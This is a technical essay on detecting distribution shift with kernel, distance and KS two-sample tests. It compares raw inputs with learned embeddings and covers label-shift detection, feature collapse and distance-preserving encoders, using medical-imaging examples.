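Kernel and distance tests get weaker as the data gain dimensions, unless the shift grows too. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. At the time, many researchers believed that these tests worked well in high dimensions, partly because of the examples they chose. For example, two normal distributions in one dimension might have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at 0 and 1. In d dimensions, with the same standard deviation in every dimension and the first centre still at zero, the second centre could be (1, 0, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, 1, …, 1). An earlier experiment with the all-ones version had found that power hardly fell, but in that version every new dimension adds evidence of the shift, so the problem gets easier as d grows.

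Reddi and colleagues call a series of examples "fair" if the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions stays the same as dimensions are added. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over draws from p. It measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, to someone who knows both distributions exactly. For the two normal distributions it is

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ²

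where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres and σ is the standard deviation. With the second centre at (1, 0, 0, …, 0), the KL divergence is ½ in any number of dimensions, so the example is fair. With the centre at (1, 1, 1, …, 1), it is d/2.

In the fair example, every dimension after the first adds only noise. In d dimensions, the squared distance between two points averages 2d if they come from the same distribution and 2d + 1 if they come from different ones, so the shift adds only 1. The squared distance within one distribution has a standard deviation of √(8d), which is about 9 in 10 dimensions and about 79 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a standard small image of a handwritten digit.

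The MMD shrinks accordingly. For a Gaussian kernel with a width set by the median rule, Reddi and colleagues derived

MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (σ²(d + 2)e)

where e is about 2.718. In the example, this gives about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0005 in 784. One can estimate the MMD just as accurately in high dimensions as in low ones, which had made the test look safe, but the value that has to be told apart from zero is much smaller. The decline is polynomial, here roughly 1/d. With a much narrower kernel it is exponential. Power fell in every simulation, whatever the width, though these covered particular distributions and Reddi and colleagues did not claim to have settled the general case.

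Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) showed in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* that when dimensions vastly outnumber samples, the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. Suppose the reference images vary a lot in their top halves and little in their bottom halves, and the candidate images have the same means but the opposite pattern. The total variance is also the same, so the test would have almost no power. Strong correlations between dimensions, such as those between neighbouring pixels, weaken this result.

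Raw images may be easier to compare than their pixel count suggests, mainly because their pixels are correlated. Handwritten digits, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible 784-pixel images. Cheng and Xie (2021) proved in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* that if data lie on or near a low-dimensional curved surface, the power of a kernel test depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of coordinates. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) points out that this requires a well-chosen kernel width, and that the kernel used in the proof, which treats all directions alike, may work poorly in practice.

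Embeddings often have many coordinates too. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) estimated that 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts lie near a surface of about eight dimensions. The surface is so curved that it takes 160 directions to capture 90% of the variance. So for embeddings, as for pixels, it isn't obvious which dimension to use in the MMD formula.

Whether extra pixels make a shift harder to detect also depends on the shift. If a new scanner brightens every pixel slightly, more pixels provide more evidence, as in the all-ones example. A small mark in one corner is closer to the fair example.

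### The cost of one test per pixel

Testing each dimension separately avoids computing distances in high dimensions but requires a correction for the number of tests. At a significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/784, or about 0.00006, for the pixels of a digit image, and 0.05/10, or 0.005, for the ten class probabilities that a digit classifier produces.

The pixel threshold is 78 times stricter, but the difference required to meet it is only slightly larger. With 1,000 images in each set, a KS test detects a shift in one of the ten probabilities when the two cumulative distributions differ by at least about 0.08, and in one of the 784 pixels when they differ by at least about 0.10. The bigger problem is that a shift in what the images show may not change any single pixel's distribution by that much. If the candidate set has fewer zeros than the reference set, each pixel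 will be white slightly more or less often, whereas the distribution of the classifier's probability for "zero" will change directly.

### Why pixel distance departs from meaning

Suppose someone draws a 4 in white on a black background, with strokes two pixels wide. The right-hand stroke is 20 pixels tall. The left-hand stroke is 10 pixels tall and starts at the same height, and a crossbar six pixels long joins its bottom end to the right-hand stroke. Adding an identical bar across the top turns the 4 into a 9 and changes 12 pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, the Euclidean distance between the two images is √12, or about 3.5.

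Moving the original 4 two pixels to the right leaves it a 4 but changes 112 pixels, so the distance between the two images is √112, or about 10.6. That is three times the distance between the original 4 and a 9 in the same place. Photographs have the same problem, since pictures of two different birds against the same blue sky share most of their pixels.

When the digits in two sets vary in position and slant, pixel distances are large within each set as well as between them, so the small extra distance between a 4 and a 9 is hard for a two-sample test to detect. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) measured this effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by comparing raw pixels with 84-dimensional embeddings from a digit classifier. It used the MMD with a Gaussian kernel and a significance level of 0.01. With six images in each set, the test distinguished 4s from 9s in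 8% of trials on pixels and 99% on embeddings. For 3s and 5s, the figures were 22% and 100%. For 1s and 7s, which differ more in shape, the test did nearly as well on pixels (93%) as on embeddings (99%). With ten images in each set, the test on pixels still distinguished 4s from 9s in only 37% of trials.

This experiment strongly favoured embeddings, because the encoder had learned from thousands of labelled digits to separate the classes being tested. A shift that the encoder's training did not prepare it for would be a harder test.

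### The "Failing Loudly" comparison

*Failing Loudly* is the founding comparison of raw inputs and learned vectors, and it covered a much wider range of shifts. Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 pixel values each. For each dataset they trained the encoders on one part of the data, kept 10,000 images as a source of reference sets, and altered another 10,000 to simulate a shift. There were ten types of shift:

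- Gaussian noise at three strengths, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100
- rotation, sideways movement and zoom, again at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to make a classifier fail
- "knock-out", which removes images of one class
- a medium image transformation combined with knock-out
- a medium image transformation combined with the removal of every class but one.

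Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers tested candidate sets of between 10 and 10,000 images at a significance level of 0.05, and repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

They ran the tests on raw pixels and on several shorter vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the 32 directions in which the training images vary most. A sparse random projection mixes the pixels at random into 32 numbers. They also used two autoencoders, which are networks designed to compress an image and then reconstruct it. One was trained, the other kept its initial random weights, and each compressed the image to 32 numbers. They also used an image classifier's ten class probabilities (its softmax outputs), partly because earlier theory had shown that these can reveal label shift.

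For each representation, Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each dimension, with the Bonferroni correction, and a kernel test based on the MMD, with the median rule. They ran the kernel test on at most 1,000 images because it takes so much computation. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected, averaged over both datasets and all types of shift.

| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | Kernel, 100 images | Kernel, 1,000 images |
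|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| PCA | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Random projection | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Softmax outputs | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |

With 1,000 images, the KS tests detected 54% of shifts on raw pixels and 70% on softmax outputs. The other four representations reduced hundreds or thousands of dimensions to 32, but detection stayed between 54% and 56%. Reducing the dimensions alone therefore made almost no difference to the KS tests at that sample size. Besides having fewer dimensions, the softmax outputs came from a classifier that had learned from labels which features separate the classes.

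A representation that works well with one test can work poorly with another. The kernel test reversed the order, detecting 55% of shifts on raw pixels, 61% on the untrained autoencoder and only 50% on softmax outputs. Each percentage averages about 300 comparisons, so a gap of five or six points could be partly chance, but the drop from 70% to 50% on the same softmax outputs is too large to be explained by chance.

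The median rule is a likely reason. A confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, so two images from different classes have outputs about √2 apart. With ten classes, most pairs of images come from different classes, so the median rule sets the kernel's width to match that distance. If a shift lowers the classifier's typical confidence from 0.999 to 0.99, the outputs move by only about 0.01, which hardly changes the values of such a wide kernel. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect the same change easily.

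The average also depends on which shifts the researchers chose. With 1,000 images, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 97% of strong image transformations and 83% of adversarial shifts, but only 40% of knock-outs and 10% of shifts that added weak noise. Softmax outputs would have had a lower average on a benchmark with more noise shifts and fewer rotations.

Comparing how often the label classifier chose each class detected 46% of shifts with 1,000 images, while comparing its full softmax probabilities detected 70%. A classifier two-sample test detected only 21% with 100 images, but had caught up with raw pixels by 1,000, when it detected 51%. This test had to learn from the two samples alone, whereas the label classifier had already learned from at least 40,000 training images, so some of the advantage of softmax outputs comes from extra data.

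### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this benchmark in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, using KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and the kernel test on raw pixels. Across sample sizes, each method's detection rate differed from the original by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 images, the kernel test on pixels came within one point of the original 55%, but random projections did about 14 points worse than in the original, and it is still unclear why. The reproduction left out softmax outputs and autoencoders, so it confirms how raw pixels perform but not how much better embeddings are.

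It also breaks down the raw-pixel results by type of shift. With 1,000 images, KS tests on CIFAR-10 pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts, and the kernel test detected 7%. An adversarial change alters each pixel so little that the pixel's distribution looks almost the same. The small changes still have a large effect on the classifier because they all push its output in the same direction. That is also why KS tests on softmax outputs could detect most of these shifts in the original study.

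Raw-pixel tests also missed many knock-outs, which would be equivalent to label shift in a hospital. The kernel test detected 60% of them on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS tests, on pixels or projections, detected at most 27% on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. Combined shifts were much easier to detect, and all three methods detected every one on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10.

Tests on pixels did better against noise. The KS tests needed 50 images to bring their typical p-value below 0.05 when noise affected every candidate image, 200 when it affected half of them, and 10,000 when it affected a tenth.

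### When raw inputs are the better choice

With enough data, a test that learns from the data can detect more shifts from raw pixels than from a classifier's outputs. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) used the *Failing Loudly* benchmark to evaluate a classifier two-sample test that compares average scores. Software chose and tuned the model automatically. With 10,000 images, the test detected 87% of shifts on raw pixels, which was higher than any result in the original *Failing Loudly* study, and 72% on softmax outputs. With 1,000 images, the rates were similar, at 67% on raw pixels and 65% on softmax outputs. With 50 images, the test detected more shifts on softmax outputs (42%) than on raw pixels (37%).

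Noise accounted for much of the difference. With 1,000 images, the learned test detected weak noise in 63% of trials on pixels and 3% on softmax outputs. It detected weak rotations, movements and zooms in 53% of trials on pixels and 83% on softmax outputs. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which the classifier's outputs make some shifts easy to find in small samples and others almost impossible to find in samples of any practical size. The model trained on pixels was designed for tabular data, so a model designed for images might have needed less data.

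A good image classifier is supposed to ignore faint noise, so its outputs are a poor way to detect a failing sensor. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* compared clean digits with noisy or watermarked copies, using an encoder that had been trained on noisy digits. No p-value fell below 0.85, even when the noise varied as much as the image itself. This was partly because the two sets contained the same digits, which made them more alike than independent samples would be. But embeddings from an encoder trained to ignore noise should also be expected to show little of it.

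Simple checks of the raw data are also better for finding formatting faults. Suppose the second hospital exports its X-rays with brightness values from 0 to 4,095, where the first used 0 to 255. If the software rescales each image before it reaches the encoder, the embeddings may hardly change. If the software turns every value above 255 white, the embeddings will probably change a lot, but the distance won't show why. Checking the largest pixel value in a single image would both detect the fault and identify it.

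Raw inputs also suit tables with a few meaningful columns, which may not need an encoder. Pullu and colleagues tested a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system. Before running any two-sample test, they counted the distinct values in each column and found that 148 of the 158 ordinary numeric columns, including the counts of users and shopping carts, contained only zeros. They selected ten working columns and added an artificial label, which they changed partway through the data. A fast approximation of the MMD detected the stronger changes in 80.4% of the affected blocks of rows and gave false alarms in 3.2% of the unaffected ones. It detected none of the weakest changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

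One of those false alarms turned out to be a real difference in the data. The rows in that block described product collections that were 19% larger on average than elsewhere, and their similarity scores were 11 to 13% lower. Because the columns had names, the researchers could describe the shift in ordinary terms. A change in coordinate 212 of an embedding would have been much harder to interpret.

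However, a test on raw inputs can fail even with a small table. KS tests on the same columns indicated a shift in every block, including the unaffected ones. Two of the columns held identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, and the researchers had sampled the reference and candidate rows differently. The gap in those columns was about 0.20 whether or not the label had changed, while the change they were looking for produced a gap of only about 0.06. Pullu and colleagues suggest removing such columns or drawing both samples in the same way. They did not test embeddings of the table, so their results show that raw columns can work well, but not that they work better than embeddings.

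An audit may also need a test that does not depend on a model. If a company retrains its encoder, the embedding distance between two sets of X-rays can change even though the images have not, and two auditors with different encoders can reach different conclusions. Anyone with the images can repeat a test on pixels. With a characteristic kernel and enough images, that test can also detect differences that an encoder would remove, although a hospital may not have enough images, particularly to detect label shift. An auditor can run both tests and apply a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images in each set, correcting for the second test increases the gap needed for significance in a KS test on one of 784 pixels by only about 3%.

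## What an embedding can and cannot reveal about a shift

The second premise in the case for embedding distances is that embeddings keep the differences that matter. If the embeddings of two sets come from different distributions, the inputs must too, but inputs from different distributions can still have embeddings with the same distribution.

### What a difference between embeddings proves

Let f be an encoder and S any set of embeddings. An input has an embedding in S exactly when it is one of the inputs that f maps into S. Mathematicians write the set of these inputs as f⁻¹(S), so

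P(f(x) is in S) = P(x is in f⁻¹(S))

If the reference and candidate inputs have the same distribution, the right-hand side is the same for both, whatever S is, so the embeddings have the same distribution too. Therefore, if the embeddings have different distributions, the inputs must as well. This holds even for a poor encoder, as long as it treats both sets alike. An encoder trained on the reference images may treat them differently from the candidate images.

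*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) applies this inference to Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. Its 1.6 million training tweets all originally contained emoticons, while its 359 test tweets mention subjects from a list. A linear classifier on embeddings from the language model GPT-2 correctly identified which group a new tweet came from 91% of the time. Accuracy was still 87% when random weights replaced GPT-2's trained ones, so an untrained encoder was enough to show a shift.

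The distribution of inputs can shift without changing the distribution of their embeddings. Suppose an X-ray has only two features, whether it shows an opacity and whether it came from a portable scanner, and an encoder keeps only the first. At both hospitals 20% of images show an opacity, regardless of scanner, but portable scanners produce 10% of the images at the first hospital and 90% at the second. The embeddings have the same distribution at both hospitals, so a test on them will report a shift no more often than its false alarm rate, however many images it uses. When two sets have the same embedding distribution, each group of inputs that share an embedding makes up the same fraction of both sets, but the mix of inputs within a group can differ in any way.

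Some encoders give every input its own embedding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, which predict text one token at a time, any two different prompts have different final embeddings with probability 1, given random initial weights and ordinary training. Billions of comparisons in six models turned up no exceptions. For such a model, any change in the distribution of prompts changes the distribution of embeddings, but the change may be far too small to detect with a few hundred prompts. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the many image encoders whose activation function replaces every negative number with zero.

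### Why an encoder cannot add information

Two measures of the difference between distributions make the loss precise. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The other measure is the KL divergence from the previous section. Write p′ and q′ for the distributions of the embeddings. The data-processing inequality states that

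TV(p′, q′) ≤ TV(p, q)

KL(p′, q′) ≤ KL(p, q)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives the inequality for a family of measures that includes both of these. For total variation, it holds because the probability of an embedding is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that share it, and summing can cancel differences between p and q but can't enlarge them. For example, if p is 0.1 above q for one of these inputs and 0.1 below q for another, the two differences cancel.

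In the scanner example, the total variation distance between the two hospitals' images is 0.8 and the KL divergence is about 1.76. Both are 0 for the embeddings. But an encoder doesn't always reduce these measures. Suppose the scanners stay the same and opacities go from 20% of images to 40%. The total variation distance is then 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 0.09, for both the images and the embeddings. Discarding the scanner information doesn't reduce either measure here because the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the same for all images that share an embedding.

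### How a test on embeddings can still have more power

Any test on embeddings is also a test on raw inputs, with the encoder as its first step, so the best possible test on raw inputs is at least as powerful as the best possible test on embeddings. Yet Rabanser and colleagues detected more shifts with KS tests on a classifier's outputs than on pixels. This can happen because the best test depends on exactly how the two distributions differ, which nobody knows beforehand. The tests people use in practice check for differences in every direction at once, so irrelevant variation hides the relevant differences.

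In the previous section's example, only the first of 784 dimensions shifts. Suppose we draw 20 points from each distribution and use the squared distance between the two sample means as the test statistic. With no shift, the statistic averages 78.4 and has a standard deviation of about 4. The shift raises that average by only 1, so at a significance level of 0.05 the test has a power of about 8%.

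Suppose an encoder keeps the shifted dimension and drops the other 783. Without a shift, the statistic has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The shift still adds 1, and the power is about 89%. The KL divergence is ½ with or without the encoder, so the encoder neither adds nor loses information about the shift. Someone who knew which dimension to test could get the same power from the raw data. Training an encoder on other data provides a guess about where to look.

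A guess about which directions in an embedding will reveal a shift can be wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distances to detect unfamiliar images, with embeddings from four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the most useful directions in the embeddings raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection much worse on others. A hospital, for example, can't choose directions this way for a shift it hasn't seen yet.

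The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to distances built from Euclidean ones, such as the energy distance. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) notes that total variation stays the same under any one-to-one mapping. An encoder that multiplies every number by 10 therefore leaves total variation unchanged, but it multiplies the energy and Wasserstein distances by 10. Embeddings can be further apart than the raw inputs, and the sizes of distances from different encoders aren't comparable.

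Stretching some dimensions of an embedding more than others can change the power of a permutation test. Multiplying every dimension by 10 has no effect, because the distances for the shuffled data grow by the same factor. In the 784-dimensional example, multiplying only the shifted dimension by 100 raises the power from 8% to about 89% without removing anything, and dividing it by 100 lowers the power to about 5%, the false alarm rate. So an encoder that loses no information can still hide a shift from a standard test. But stretching can't separate two identical distributions, so a real difference between the embedding distributions still proves that the input distributions differ.

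### Black box shift detection

Under label shift, with a suitable classifier, equal embedding distributions prove that the inputs have the same distribution. The argument comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). Its example is a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. Months later, it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia, and the clinic wants to know whether the true rate has changed.

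Let ŷ be the label that the classifier predicts. Its frequency in the new data is

q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ | y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the true labels y. Under label shift, patients with a given true label have the same distribution of images as before. The classifier hasn't changed either, so it makes the same mistakes on them at the same rates, and q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y). Therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

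One can measure p(ŷ | y) on labelled reference data. Arrange these probabilities in a matrix C with one column for each true label, which is a form of the classifier's confusion matrix. Then

predicted-label frequencies = C × true-label frequencies

The same equation holds for the reference data. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in predicted-label frequencies = C × change in true-label frequencies

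If C is invertible, the left-hand side is zero only when the true frequencies haven't changed, so a two-sample test on predicted labels will detect any label shift, given enough data.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. The classifier labels 90% of the images in A as A and 20% of the images in B as A, so the columns of C are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). If the classes are equally common, the classifier predicts A for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of images and B for 45%. If the true mix moves to 80% A and 20% B, the predictions move to 76% and 24%. Solving for the true share of A from the predicted 76% gives (0.76 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8.

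If both columns were (0.6, 0.4), the predictions would be 60% and 40% regardless of the true mix, so no number of images would reveal the shift.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, since one that is always wrong works as well as a perfect one. But the test is weak when the columns are similar. With columns of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the same change in the true mix moves the predictions by 3 percentage points instead of 21, so detecting it takes roughly 50 times as many images.

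Lipton and colleagues write that C is invertible in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for images of that class than for images of any other. That condition guarantees invertibility for two or three classes, but not for four. Suppose the columns of C are (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25), (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.5). The condition holds, yet true frequencies of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% produce the same predictions as true frequencies of 10%, 10%, 40% and 40%, namely 25% for every class. It is therefore safer to check directly that C is invertible, which is possible before deployment.

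Rare diseases cause a more common failure. If pneumonia affects 1% of patients, a cautious classifier might label every image normal, so both columns of its confusion matrix are the same. Its probabilities may still be informative. If it gives sick patients an average pneumonia probability of 10% and healthy ones 1%, the average over all images will rise when pneumonia becomes more common. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the probabilities in such cases.

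The predicted label is a function of the classifier's embedding, so if the embeddings have the same distribution at two hospitals, the predicted labels do too. Under label shift, if the classifier's confusion matrix C is invertible, the true labels must then have the same frequencies, and so the images have the same distribution.

The derivation assumes label shift, and that every label in the new data also occurs in the reference data. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look hazy, the classifier will predict pneumonia more often even though pneumonia is no more common, and inverting the matrix will give a false estimate of its prevalence. Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check, which is to estimate the new label frequencies, weight the reference images so that their labels match those frequencies, and compute the MMD between the weighted reference images and the new ones. If the MMD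 is much larger than sampling error would explain, something besides the label frequencies has changed.

### Feature collapse

Training can lead an encoder to give unfamiliar inputs the same embeddings as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem "feature collapse" in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Training moves the embedding of each training image towards those of its class, but it does not constrain where the encoder places images unlike the training data.

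Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated feature collapse with points on a plane in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. A network trained to tell two clusters apart mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line, which was enough for the task. A point far from both clusters in the original plane landed on top of one of them.

The same thing happens with photographs. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their embeddings overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

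A set-level test would do better in some cases. Suppose an embedding places dogs in the same region as cats, and one third of the reference set is cats. If the candidate set is all dogs, nearly all of its embeddings will lie in the cat region, which is easy to detect. But if dogs only replace the cats, the two sets of embeddings may look nearly the same.

Good accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't rule out feature collapse. In a small experiment, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compared networks that performed equally well and found that test accuracy alone could not show which had collapsed.

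Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that the problem is especially severe when all the training data are of one kind, such as chest X-rays. They divide an image into features that identify its class and independent features that identify its domain, for example the features that make it an X-ray at all. In their model, training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, z is the embedding, and β sets the balance between compressing the image and predicting the label. If every training image is an X-ray, the domain features don't help to predict the label. Keeping them raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best embedding drops them entirely.

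Real networks don't necessarily compress this thoroughly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They fine-tuned a network on each of several single-domain datasets and tested each network on images from entirely different domains, such as handwritten digits. Nearest-neighbour distances between embeddings detected these images with an average AUROC of 0.911. That is poor for such an easy task but far above chance, so the embeddings must have kept some information that distinguishes the domains.

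### Distance-preserving networks

The main remedy is to stop the encoder from bringing distant inputs together. A bi-Lipschitz encoder satisfies

L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ U ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where L and U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the embedding.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) add a penalty to the training objective whenever the network's output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. Penalising only strong responses did not work, since a network that gives every input the same embedding avoids that penalty. They concede that the two-sided penalty could in theory still allow collapse, and that why it works needs more explanation.

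Another method uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that f(x) = x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If g multiplies distances by at most c, and c is below 1, then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖

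With c = 0.5, for example, no layer can shrink a distance by more than half.

The 2021 paper tested whether two kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. With the bi-Lipschitz constraint, both had an AUROC of about 0.96. Without it, one had 0.498, no better than chance, and the other had 0.876. The constrained and unconstrained models also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap.

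Later work has found limits to both the guarantee and its benefits. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that most researchers let c exceed 1 because it works better in practice, although the proof then no longer holds. Image networks also reduce the resolution between layers, which makes images that differ only in fine detail indistinguishable. An encoder that turns 50,000 continuous pixel values into 1,024 numbers can't satisfy the strict lower bound anyway, because any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same embedding.

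*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, but mostly because of the residual connections. Training a network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it did not prevent collapse.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that strengthening the bi-Lipschitz constraint did not reliably improve detection. They suspect that Euclidean distance between images is the wrong thing to preserve. The handwritten digits in the previous section support this suspicion, because a 4 was closer in pixels to a 9 than to a copy of itself shifted two pixels to the right.

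Postels and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty scores separated correct predictions from incorrect ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A score based on the density of embeddings in a distance-preserving network had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary classifier's softmax outputs. Another distance-preserving method, whose score came from the model's predictions, reached 0.83.

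### Whether invariance is a fault or a merit

An encoder is invariant to a feature if changing the feature leaves the embedding the same. Researchers disagree about whether this is bad for shift detection. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) give an example with two features that both normally lie within a few units of zero. The label depends almost entirely on the sign of one of them, so a classifier can ignore the other. Then an input arrives in which the ignored feature is 1,000. Someone should know about this if the feature is a medical measurement, but the classifier should ignore it if the feature is the temperature on a distant planet, and the training data are the same in both cases.

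The case for invariance is that a model's answers depend only on its embeddings. If the embeddings keep the same distribution, so do the answers, and an alarm about a new logo in the corner of every X-ray would waste the hospital's time. Equal embedding distributions also guarantee equal accuracy if the probability of each label depends on the image only through its embedding, and in the same way at both hospitals. Embeddings and labels then have the same joint distribution. Forcing an encoder to keep irrelevant features can also do harm. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, networks trained on ordinary handwritten digits did worse on coloured ones when their architecture made them encode colour.

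Critics of invariance can reply that this condition may fail just when a warning is most needed. Suppose that an opacity means pneumonia in 90% of adults but only 50% of children, that clear lungs always mean no pneumonia, and that the first hospital treats only adults. If 20% of that hospital's images show an opacity, a classifier that relies only on opacities is 98% accurate there. At a children's hospital where 20% of images also show an opacity, the embeddings have the same distribution, but the accuracy is 90%. A child's X-ray looks different from an adult's, so a test on raw images could have detected the change.

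Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier's embeddings to find unfamiliar inputs is a mistake in principle, because training a classifier does not require it to learn what sets unfamiliar classes apart. They trained a linear classifier on labeled familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, and it still made many errors in separating them on the harder datasets. They call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the embeddings, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might have found differences that a linear one could not. Still, a method with no unfamiliar examples to learn from would usually do worse than their linear classifier.

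An encoder's invariance to a feature is easiest to defend when that feature varied in the training data. If the first hospital used many kinds of scanner and the kind never helped to predict the diagnosis, there is good evidence that it doesn't matter. But if all the hospital's patients were adults, there is no evidence about children, and the encoder's invariance to age is an accident of the data. In practice, encoders also keep some features that their own classifiers don't use, as Badea and colleagues showed with altered embeddings, so a test on embeddings is usually less invariant than a test on the model's answers.

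A monitoring system can combine encoders. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, embeddings from a general-purpose image encoder detected images from other domains with an average AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.911 for the fine-tuned network. For unseen classes within the same domain, the general-purpose encoder did worse, at 0.651 compared with 0.761. Using the general-purpose encoder to reject images from other domains and the fine-tuned network to check the rest for unseen classes gave 0.992 on the first task and 0.758 on the second, close to the better encoder's result on each.

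## Which model and which layer should supply the embeddings

A hospital that monitors a pneumonia classifier can take a vector for each X-ray from the classifier's outputs, its last hidden layer, or any of its middle layers. It can also run the X-rays through a separate encoder, such as a network trained on X-rays without diagnostic labels or a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for general use).

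Each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. If the distribution of the outputs changes, the distribution of every earlier layer must have changed too, but a shift can change the early layers without changing the distribution of the outputs. With unlimited data, an early layer would therefore be the safest choice. With a few hundred images it may not be, because early layers also contain more variation unrelated to the shift. An early-layer embedding can also miss a shift that appears in a later layer if it keeps only part of the early layer's information, such as an average over positions.

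### The deployed model's outputs

The usual way to test outputs is to run a KS test on each class probability with a Bonferroni correction, and this method did best in the *Failing Loudly* comparison. Roschewitz and colleagues compared it with the MMD on embeddings, using chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States and retinal photographs from three countries. They changed the mix of diagnoses, sexes, scanners or collection sites in the candidate sets, and ran each test 200 times.

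Outputs were best for detecting a change in prevalence, such as a rise in pneumonia from 4% of X-rays to 20%, but poor for most other changes. When the researchers changed the proportion of women among the chest X-rays, the test on outputs detected the shift less than 5% of the time, no better than the false alarm rate. When they changed the mix of scanners in a set of 250 mammogram examinations, it detected 25% of shifts, while tests on embeddings from every trained encoder detected at least 80%.

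If the hospital only wants to know whether the classifier's answers have changed, these misses may not matter. But the answers can become less accurate while keeping the same distribution, for example if the classifier overlooks more cases of pneumonia and raises an equal number of extra false alarms.

### The last hidden layer

The last hidden layer is a common choice. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, takes its embeddings from immediately before the classification layer. An early case for doing so came from Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*. They trained a network on other data, ran both samples through it, and computed

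S = (nm / (n + m)) ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

where n and m are the sample sizes and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings. A permutation test supplied the p-value. Another version of the test divided by the covariance, after reducing the embeddings to √((n + m)/2) dimensions, or 10 for two samples of 100.

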